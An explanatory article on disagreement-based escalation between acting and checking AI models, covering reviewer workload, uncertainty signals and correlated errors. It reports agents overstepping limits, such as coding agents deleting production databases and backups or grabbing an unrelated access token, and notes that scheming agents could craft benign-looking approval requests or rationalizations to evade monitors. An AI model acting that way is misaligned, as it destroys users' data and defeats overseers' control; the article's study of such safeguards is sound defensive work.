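# Disagreement-Based Escalation and Justification Modules as Safeguards for Autonomous AI

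## How escalation and justification are meant to reduce risk

Disagreement-based escalation is a safeguard for AI systems that act without waiting for a person at every step. A second AI model judges what the first one proposes to do. If the two judgments differ, the surrounding software stops the action and hands the decision to a person, or sometimes to a stronger AI system. A justification module produces stated reasons for the proposal. Engineers can build either one without the other, but they work well together because the reviewer of an escalated case can check the reasons as well as the proposed action.

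Agents are the systems that need such a safeguard. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) defines coding agents as AI tools that use large language models and can call external tools to carry out software development tasks. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function. For example, the call `remove_file(path="Downloads/preview.png", mode="trash")`, from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), moves a picture to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Changing one argument would delete the picture permanently. Wu and colleagues point out that some effects of tool calls never appear in the code an agent delivers, so a person who reads only the finished code can miss them. The safeguard should therefore check a call after the model writes it and before the software runs it.

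### One case from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free disk space on a company's servers. The acting model, meaning the AI system that proposes or takes the action under review, finds a 400-gigabyte database called "orders-copy" and proposes a tool call to delete it. Despite its name, this is the production database that the company's shop runs on. A checking model, a second model that judges the same case or the proposed action, receives the engineer's request and the proposed call. It outputs "block" because the engineer named no database and the deletion is irreversible. The software holds the call and passes the case to a reviewer, the person who decides escalated cases.

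The acting model reads the log of a test server by mistake and justifies deleting the database on the grounds that no application has connected to it in 90 days. The reviewer sees the command, the objection and this justification. The reviewer checks the claim against the database's connection log, finds thousands of connections from the same morning, and refuses the deletion.

Proposals differ on how much information the reviewer should receive. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a governance design for agents, the escalation message contains a description of the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation, and the agent's reasoning about whether the action is permissible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a longer list, including who owns the decision, what is at stake, which options exist, and why the decision cannot be automated. In the disk example, the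 last item would matter most, because the reviewer would learn from it that neither model had information about whether anybody still used the database.

Several products already use one model to check another's actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model in Google's browser that vetoes proposed actions when they do not serve the user's goal. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a similar check in its coding agent, Codex. The acting model works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but must request approval to step outside it. A checking model approves or denies the request and gives a rationale. After a denial, the acting model must find a safer path or stop and ask the user.

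Very few of these actions reach a person. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the checking model, which denied 7, and 3 of those denials ended with a question to the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Anthropic runs a similar check in its coding agent Claude Code and has since made it the default on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

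### Which risks the safeguard addresses

In the disk example, the model got a fact wrong, read "free disk space" more broadly than the engineer meant, and took an irreversible action. Real incidents are similar. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and destroyed a rental platform's live data and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) adds that the agent was working in a practice environment, hit a credential that did not match, and looked for a fix instead of asking. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a person watching a screen to step in, so only a check that holds the call before it runs would help with actions like this.

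Replit's agent violated a clear instruction when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running system (Fortune, 2025).

Agents also often exceed their authority in tests. Pochampally cites the AuthorizationBench benchmark, in which agents acted beyond what the user had authorized in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often when they asked first. Training the acting model to ask may not be enough, because in Pochampally's own experiments each of ten models stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action from the same scenario. For one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. These results favour giving the judgment to a separate model with no task to finish. That model could still judge poorly, since the tested models' choices among acting, asking permission, asking for information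 and refusing matched the majority label of three human annotators in only 51% to 73% of scenarios.

Ordinary access rules can't determine whether an agent should take an action either. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems separate what an agent may technically do from what the user intended. The agent in the disk example may have a valid right to delete databases, and only comparing the deletion with the engineer's request shows that it should not use that right here.

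Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating their system as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write an approval request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the checking model does not check actions.

It is harder to say how widely developers have adopted such checks. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users. Seven described workflows in which users confirm, approve or revise what the agent does. For example, one agent asks for confirmation before it runs a function that deletes a policy. Fourteen described automated validation of the agent's actions, often by a second model. One of these validators compares the agent's explanation with the steps it recommends, which comes close to a check on justifications, but its developer said the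 validator could not always determine whether the explanation matched the steps. Some developers instead made actions reversible, but found that this was not possible for every action.

The counts are rough because each developer analysed the controls for only one risk, so "seven of 35" does not mean that a fifth of the products ask for confirmation. All the participants also came from one company and had already dealt with such risks. Their doubts are more informative than the counts. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent too, since many controls run on the same kind of model as the agent, and one called the added check "another stochastic approach".

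### The argument in four premises

Adding a check reduces risk only if a chain of claims holds:

1. An error provokes disagreement.
2. The system escalates the right cases.
3. The reviewer decides better than the machine would have.
4. The justification helps the reviewer find the error.

If the checking model had also mistaken "orders-copy" for an old copy, it would have let the deletion through, and models do share mistakes. Researchers therefore have to measure how well disagreement exposes errors. A disagreement signal is a number that measures how far several model judgments of one case differ. If the acting model puts the chance that the deletion is acceptable at 0.9 and the checking model puts it at 0.1, the gap of 0.8 can serve as the signal. Researchers often grade such signals by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal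 is higher for a randomly chosen wrong case than for a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Suppose two wrong actions have gaps of 0.8 and 0.3, and three right ones have gaps of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong action has the larger gap in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right action, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Even a good ranking doesn't determine when an agent should act and when it should ask. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a check flags, and a false alarm is a harmless or correct action that it flags. A higher catch rate usually comes with more false alarms. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, compares two ways of checking 236 records of agent behaviour. One caught 91 of 125 risky records and flagged 20 of 111 safe ones. The other caught 103 risky records and flagged 35 safe ones. The paper considers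 the second setting suitable for requesting a review but not for interrupting an agent at work.

Many designs also use the model's own confidence, sending a case to a reviewer when the estimated probability of being right falls below an escalation threshold. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred decisions made at 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. An overconfident model fails to escalate decisions that a person ought to see. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models misjudge their own accuracy, and that a small and a large model of the same family can err in opposite directions. A threshold that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

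The premise about the reviewer is a comparison of two decision-makers on the cases that reach the reviewer, which may well be harder than average. The reviewer in the disk example had time and access to the right log, but someone handling their fiftieth request of the day may approve it without reading it. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve some type of action without close review.

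A justification explains why a decision is acceptable, given evidence, rules or values. It need not be faithful to the reasons that produced the decision. The system checking a decision can also provide a justification. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a reasoning model re-examines each flagged call, either allows it or keeps the flag, and explains its choice in one sentence.

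By contrast, Anthropic removes the acting model's reasons before its checking model sees the case. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its engineers write that they feared the agent could produce persuasive rationalizations for a bad action. When they included the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the checking model did worse on a test set of overeager actions. The test did not separate the effect of the messages from that of the results, and a person may be easier or harder to mislead than a model. Still, the result suggests that a justification such as "no application has connected in 90 days" can mislead a reviewer who does not open the log, even if it helps one who does.

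### The chain in numbers

For an action to be stopped under this safeguard, the system has to flag it and the reviewer has to refuse it. So:

share of harm prevented = P(flagged, given harmful) × P(stopped, given flagged and harmful)

P stands for probability. The premises about disagreement and escalation determine the first factor, the catch rate, and those about the reviewer and the justification determine the second.

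In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The check has a catch rate of 60%, so it flags 12 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 harmless actions, which is 49. The reviewer receives 61 cases, about one in five of which is harmful. If the reviewer stops half of the 12 harmful ones, the safeguard prevents 6 of the 20 harmful actions, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Of the other 14, 8 go through unflagged and 6 go through with the reviewer's approval.

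| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Reviewer stops | Cases to review | Harms prevented, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 61 | 6 |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 67 | 9 |
| 60% | 5% | 90% | 61 | about 11 |
| 80% | 20% | 37.5% | 212 | 6 |

In the bottom row, a more sensitive check catches 16 harmful actions instead of 12, but it also sends the reviewer more than three times as many actions to review. If the reviewer becomes less attentive and stops only three in eight of the harmful actions instead of one in two, six are stopped in either case, and the more sensitive check brings no gain. The share of harmful actions the check catches and the share of those the reviewer stops are separate factors in the formula, but in practice the first often affects the second.

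When harmful actions are rarer, a larger share of the escalated cases are false alarms. With 2 harmful actions in 1,000 instead of 20, the original check would send the reviewer about 51 cases, of which only one, on average, would be harmful. The formula also weights all harms equally. If one of the 20 harmful actions destroys the production database and the rest misplace temporary files, preventing 30% of them could avoid nearly all of the damage or hardly any, depending on whether the database is saved.

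Deployed checks can do better than the invented one. Anthropic reports that its full pipeline missed 17% of real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. The miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In that system, though, a flag blocks the action outright, and a person is brought in only after three denials in a row or 20 in total. A wrongly blocked action usually leads to one retry.

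This affects what the reviewer must do to decide "better than the machine would have". Compared with an unchecked agent, the reviewer in the first row of the table prevents 6 harms. A rule that refused every flagged action would prevent 12, but it would also refuse 49 harmless actions. Even if the reviewer correctly approves all 49, automatic refusal is better whenever one harm is worse than about eight needless refusals (49 divided by the 6 extra harms prevented). Deleting a production database is far worse than that, so in such cases a reviewer who misses half of the real harms does worse than automatic refusal.

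## What counts as disagreement between models

Whether an error leads to disagreement depends on what the software counts as disagreement. In the disk example, the gap between the two models' judgments would be 0.8 whichever of several causes produced it, but the right response depends on the cause. The checking model may have evidence that the shop uses the database, in which case the right response is to look up the fact. It may have read "free disk space" more narrowly, in which case the engineer should be asked what the request meant. It may accept less risk of losing data, in which case someone should decide how much risk to take. Or its output may vary at random, in which case running the check again would nearly close the gap.

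### Where the second judgment comes from

Engineers can collect several judgments of one case in three ways. They can run one model many times on the same input, and randomness in its word choice will produce some variation. They can give copies of one model different instructions, such as telling one to look for harm and another to protect free speech. Or they can ask models from different developers.

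Running the same model repeatedly shows how consistent its answers are. Copies with different instructions show whether the verdict depends on which considerations come first. Models with different training can expose a mistake that one model makes every time.

Some variation in a model's verdicts is only noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) reports that a model judging database migrations changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove chance from its choice of words. A system that runs each model only once would count such changes as disagreement between models, so engineers should first measure how often the checking model changes its verdict on the same input.

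### Counting votes and counting meanings

When several judges each answer yes or no, the usual disagreement signal is vote entropy. If a share p of the votes goes to one option and 1 − p to the other, then

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When five judges split 3–2, p = 0.6 and H = 0.97 bits. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits, almost three quarters of the 1-bit maximum for an even split, and a unanimous vote gives 0. Five yes-or-no votes can produce only these three values, so thousands of cases will tie in a large set.

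Free-text answers also need to be grouped by meaning, because two answers can differ in wording and agree in substance. Suppose a model is asked five times which database the shop runs on, and it answers "orders-copy", "The shop runs on orders-copy", "It's orders-copy", "orders-main" and "orders-main". Comparing the strings gives four different answers and an entropy of 1.92 bits, while grouping the answers by meaning gives a 3–2 split and an entropy of 0.97 bits.

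Semantic entropy is based on this second calculation. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to false statements by language models in *Nature* in 2024. A language model trained to recognise implication compares the answers in pairs and groups two answers together if each implies the other. The version tested in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of 16 uncertainty measures, also uses the probability that the answering model assigned to each answer, which some commercial models do not make available.

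Semantic entropy has an obvious blind spot. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero.

### What a different model adds

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for this situation. Software scores how similar two answers are in meaning, with 1 for the same meaning. It computes the average similarity among one model's own answers and the average similarity between those answers and other models' answers. If these averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the model's own variation is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and its total uncertainty is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The difference, 0.55, is the uncertainty that only comparison with other models can reveal.

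To make the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers per question in both cases, either all from one model or two from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average across the tasks, total uncertainty predicted errors better than variation among one model's answers. The AUROC rose most, by 0.15, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

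The improvement came from the cases that repeated sampling misses. Among the 5% of answers on which a model varied least, the wrong ones still differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. But cross-model disagreement works best as a supplement to repeated sampling. When Hamidieh and colleagues used each score to choose which answers to withhold, the cross-model score alone did worse than repeated sampling on seven of ten tasks, while the sum of the two scores did best on all ten.

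### Scoring an answer by the checker's surprise

Writing ten answers to check one is expensive. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, show how a checking model can score an answer without writing anything:

1. The acting model answers a question in the usual way.
2. Software joins the question and the answer into one text and feeds it to the checking model.
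3. The checking model processes the whole text in a single forward pass. For each token of the answer (a word or a piece of one), it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text up to that point.
4. Software looks up the probability of each token that the acting model actually wrote. From these it computes the checking model's surprise, or cross-model perplexity: exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ), where T is the number of answer tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t.
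5. From the same output, software computes the entropy of the probabilities at each position and averages it. This is the checking model's uncertainty, or cross-model entropy.

Gorbett and Jana illustrate this with the question of when the United States entered the Second World War. The acting model answers "1942", and the checking model gives that token a low probability. In an invented example, if the checking model puts 98% on 1941 and 1% each on 1940 and 1942, its surprise at "1942" is 100 but its uncertainty is only 0.16 bits. If it instead spreads its probability evenly over eight years, including 1942, its surprise is 8 and its uncertainty is 3 bits. High surprise is therefore the better sign that the checking model favours a different answer, while high uncertainty is more useful for detecting that the question is hard for it.

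They tested both scores on four tasks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects; TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, once with a text containing the answer and once without; and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs in which the checking model's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the acting model's.

| Signal | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
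|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting model's own entropy | none | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Acting model's own perplexity | none | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Asking the checker whether the answer is correct | one pass | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Checker's uncertainty | one pass | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Checker's surprise | one pass | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Comparing with the checker's own answer | one written answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
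| Semantic entropy | ten written answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On the multiple-choice exam, the checker's surprise score is far more informative than anything in the acting model's output. On trivia questions without an accompanying text, the acting model's entropy does slightly better than either of the checker's scores and takes no extra computation.

A simpler method beats both scores on every task. The checking model answers the question itself, and software compares the two answers. On the exam, the gain is tiny, and the method costs little more than a single pass because each answer is one letter. The gain and the added cost are both largest on the arithmetic problems, where the AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.90 and a written solution can run to 256 tokens.

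A checking model doesn't always have to be much better than the model it checks. On the exam, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model scored answers from an OLMo model of the same size with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy. But on trivia questions that came with a text, when Qwen checked a Mistral model of similar accuracy, the AUROC of its surprise was 0.42, worse than guessing. Surprise also stays low when both models accept the same false claim.

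When Gorbett and Jana asked the checking model directly whether an answer was correct, the results were close to guessing on three of the four tasks. This may not hold for the checks in Chrome and Codex, which also ask a model for an explicit verdict, because Gorbett and Jana used models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and larger models judge answers better. In *Why Don't You Know?*, each model estimated the probability that its own answer was right. On questions with a single right answer, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.69 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.92 for GPT-4.1.

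Another weakness of surprise is that the score can rise because of unexpected wording, even when the checking model would accept the content. This matters for agents because one command can have many equivalent forms, so a harmless tool call might get a high score. Gorbett and Jana tested only answers to questions, not tool calls.

### Disagreement about facts, meaning and values

All the measures so far assume that one answer is right, but models can also disagree about what a case means. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both valid answers because the question can be read in two ways.

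People can disagree about values even when they accept the same facts and read a request the same way. Two people may agree that an old database holds customer records that nobody has opened for years, and that the engineer's request covers it. One may still want to keep it in case a customer complains, while the other wants to delete it to protect customers' privacy. Checking a log can settle a question of fact, and the engineer can explain what the request meant, but neither resolves a disagreement about values, so somebody with the authority to decide must choose.

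Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to recognise such cases automatically in content moderation. They ran five copies of one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, on each social media post. They instructed each copy to focus on a different concern (harm, context, community norms, free expression or law). Each copy wrote a justification and voted to keep or remove the post.

The method then checks whether at least four of the five copies reached the same verdict and whether all five justifications were similar. To measure similarity, software turns each justification into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. The justifications count as similar if the average over the ten pairs is at least 0.72.

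Combining the two gives four states. Wawer and Chudziak's earlier paper from June, *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), assigns an action to each state. The table puts those actions beside the October results for 1,000 posts from a public hate-speech collection. Human disagreement is the spread of the human annotators' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| State | Justifications | Verdicts | Suggested action | Posts | Average human disagreement |
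|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | similar | agree | decide automatically | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | different | agree | decide automatically and keep the different explanations | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | similar | split | send to a person | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | different | split | look for more context | 635 | 0.73 |

The reason for the third row is that copies that describe a post the same way but reach different verdicts are probably weighing the same considerations differently. If their descriptions also differ, they may not have understood the post, and more context could help. These actions are defaults. Any case that involves a high risk or a legal duty goes to a person, and a low-risk case that would be expensive to escalate can go through automatically.

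One post in the test was a complaint that unnamed "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we built". *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* (Wawer and Chudziak), an earlier workshop poster, shows five copies of another model judging the same post. The copies focused on harm and on community norms voted to remove it, and the harm-focused copy classed the post as an attack that dehumanises a group. The other three voted to keep it because it contained no slur, named no protected group and made no direct threat. The justifications had an average similarity of 0.78, so the post counted as a convergent disagreement.

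With five votes and a threshold of four, every split is 3–2. All 762 split posts in the October test therefore have the same vote entropy, 0.97 bits, and only the justifications can distinguish them. The justifications helped somewhat when Wawer and Chudziak tried to identify the quarter of posts on which human annotators disagreed most. The four states reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy, 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for justification dissimilarity alone. A classifier trained on 200 posts with known human disagreement reached 0.73.

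Wawer and Chudziak also compared the methods by F1, a score that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. The four states scored 0.59 and dissimilarity alone scored 0.51. This advantage persisted when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 replaced GPT-5.4-Nano, but it disappeared when all five copies received the same instructions. In that case, the four states scored 0.01 lower than dissimilarity alone.

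The results support the suggested actions less well than the ranking. Convergent agreement should be the safest state for automation, but human annotators disagreed more about those posts than about posts in divergent agreement (0.59 against 0.34). Only 41 posts were in convergent agreement, so the estimate is rough. Still, when five copies of one model give the same verdict for the same reasons, their agreement may just reflect that model's tendencies. Escalating only convergent disagreements would also show a reviewer at most about half of the 250 or so most contested posts, because that state holds only 127 posts.

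The evidence for separating the two disagreement states is weaker still. In the workshop version, which used 600 posts and DeepSeek-V3, human disagreement averaged 0.81 for convergent and 0.76 for divergent disagreement, and the difference was not statistically significant. The October gap is wider, at 0.81 against 0.73. But justifications can have similar vectors because they use similar vocabulary, and justifications of opposite verdicts on the same post will naturally share many words. The poster lists separating vocabulary from reasoning as future work, using panels of different models.

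That would also address a limit of the October test, in which every panel ran on a single model. The copies in a panel share that model's knowledge and blind spots, so a split among them shows that the instructions can change the verdict but doesn't show that independent judges would disagree.

The test also measured agreement with annotators, not whether decisions improved. People may rate a post differently because they hold different values, but also because the post is unclear, they lack the surrounding conversation, or they were careless. No moderator in the study received an escalated post, so the study can't show whether escalation would reduce wrong removals. The June paper gives a sense of the possible workload. In a sample where a third of posts were highly contested, escalation based on the four states caught 85% of the contested posts, but only 40% of its flags were correct, compared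 with an expected 33% for random flagging.

### When both answers are acceptable

Suppose the acting model proposes to free disk space by deleting old log files, while the checking model, asked for its own plan, proposes to empty a download cache. The models disagree, but neither has made an error, because either plan would free enough space without destroying anything that anyone needs.

*Why Don't You Know?* shows that the usual signals work badly in such cases. Its dataset contains 539 questions, each in three versions. The first has a single right answer. The second has several acceptable answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out so much context that the only good response is to ask what the question means.

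A model that has learned the names of both factions in the English Civil War will write "Royalists" in some runs and "Parliamentarians" in others. If it chooses evenly between N right answers, each has a probability of 1/N and the semantic entropy, used as an uncertainty score, rises to log N, although the model isn't missing any knowledge. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.73 on questions with one right answer to 0.62 on questions with several for GPT-4.1, and from 0.85 to 0.65 for Llama 3.3 70B. Two smaller models showed almost no change, possibly because they had learned only one of the right answers and kept repeating it, which would mean that semantic entropy becomes less reliable as models learn more.

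Newer models have the same problem. With GPT-5.6, counting the distinct meanings among repeated answers scored 0.34 on questions with one right answer and −0.03 on questions with several. On the paper's scale, 1 means withholding answers in the best possible order and 0 means withholding them at random.

Unclear questions cause the opposite failure. Models tend to settle on one reading and answer it consistently, so uncertainty looks low. GPT-4.1 didn't ask for clarification on any of the 539 unclear questions. In the disk example, both models could take "free disk space" as permission to delete databases, and their agreement would hide the need to ask the engineer whether the request included that.

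Software might handle these cases better if it could recognise them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained error predictors that treat ambiguous and unambiguous questions differently, which substantially improved the predictions for some uncertainty measures. But on one set of questions, standard uncertainty measures were poor at separating the ambiguous from the clear, with an AUROC of about 0.54. Using the internal activations of a Llama model raised the AUROC to up to 0.73, but customers of a closed commercial model usually can't see its activations.

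Most of this evidence comes from sampling a single model. Using different models doesn't remove the difficulty, since Hamidieh and colleagues found their cross-model measure least useful on news summarisation, where an article can have many good summaries.

Comparing models' judgments of one proposal avoids many false alarms that comparing two proposals would raise. A checking model that would have emptied the cache can still approve deleting the logs. The checks in Chrome and Codex compare judgments in this way. But explicit judgments also become less reliable when several answers are right. In that case, the AUROC of GPT-4.1's estimates of its own correctness dropped from 0.92 to about 0.63.

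The post about "these people" is harder. Both answers are again acceptable, since reasonable moderators could keep it or remove it. But the outcomes aren't interchangeable, as they are with logs and cache, because removing the post silences its author and keeping it exposes a group of people to hostility. A person should make that choice even if neither model is wrong, whereas asking an engineer to choose between logs and cache wastes their time. Both cases can produce the same 3–2 vote, so the system's designer has to specify which choices matter enough to need a person, as Wawer and Chudziak do with their rules for high risk and legal duties.

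## When models make the same mistake

If both models in the disk example had mistaken "orders-copy" for a spare copy, the system would have flagged nothing. In a false agreement like this, both models accept the same false claim, so neither objects. The premise that errors cause disagreement holds only to the extent that models make different mistakes.

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides which output to use. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected when the outputs differed too much. Some researchers proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output is correct wherever they agree. These methods rely on separately written programs failing independently.

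*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

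Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification, and the shared faults appeared at both universities, so working separately gives little protection against mistakes that the problem makes likely.

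Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. They had concluded only that using several versions may still help, but less than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which takes up the question for AI-written programs, cites later work by Hatton showing that several versions can bring useful gains even when their failures are not independent.

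### How correlation hides errors

The size of the loss depends on how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap. Take a set of false claims. Let p₁ be the share that one model accepts and p₂ the share that the other accepts. For each claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if not, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of the two errors is therefore FA − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the error correlation r, which is zero when the models err independently. Rearranging gives

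FA = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to calculate the share of a model's errors that disagreement exposes. For the more accurate model, that share is 1 − FA/min(p₁, p₂). For a weaker acting model, it is 1 − FA/p₁, where p₁ is the acting model's error rate.

Suppose the acting model accepts 10% of false claims and the checking model accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, that rate rises by 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2 percentage points, where 0.300 and 0.218 are the standard deviations of the two models' errors.

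| Error correlation | False agreement | Checking model's errors exposed | Acting model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% | 62% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% | 50% |

False agreement rises tenfold across the rows, although neither model's accuracy changes. At r = 0.3, the checking model accepts 5% of all false claims but about 25% of those that the acting model accepts. An engineer who tests the checking model on its own would measure only the 5% rate.

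### False agreement in 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical implication and film reviews.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They looked at the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits the dividing line by logistic regression.

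Probes might help catch shared mistakes if models that give the same wrong answer still differ internally. Two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their text answers, and 9.1% when judged by mass-mean probes, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that both methods called equally many claims true. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The part of false agreement that independent errors would produce, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better model's errors.

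Engineers often choose a checking model from a different developer in the hope of getting different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowers correlation but does little about false agreement:

| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
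| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement in this test, so lowering it somewhat reduces false agreement by about one percentage point. The comparison is also flawed because two families had only one model each, both rather inaccurate, and those models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the mass-mean probes, mixed pairs still did better by 0.9 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared models of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more useful than knowing who made the two models.

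Measuring how often two models make the same mistake normally requires the right answers, which nobody has for new cases. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, the consistency floor. They give both models a claim and its complement, worded so that exactly one is true, such as that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and software can detect this without doing any arithmetic. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The floor is the fraction of claim pairs on which this happens, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

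The rate of false agreement can be much higher than this floor, though. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% while false agreement is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and look like correct ones. In the disk example, the software could ask both models separately whether "orders-copy" is in use and whether it is idle. The case would count toward the floor if both models answered yes to both questions, but not if both consistently answered that the database was idle.

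When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement in text answers, depending on the dataset. With probes, it captured 5% to 77%. On the three harder datasets in this test, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted in their text answers was false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. More unlabelled data wouldn't close the gap, because swapping which claim in a pair is true leaves every observed answer the same.

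In the experiment, models gave one-word verdicts with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they judged ready-made claims instead of other models' output. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

### Counting effective votes

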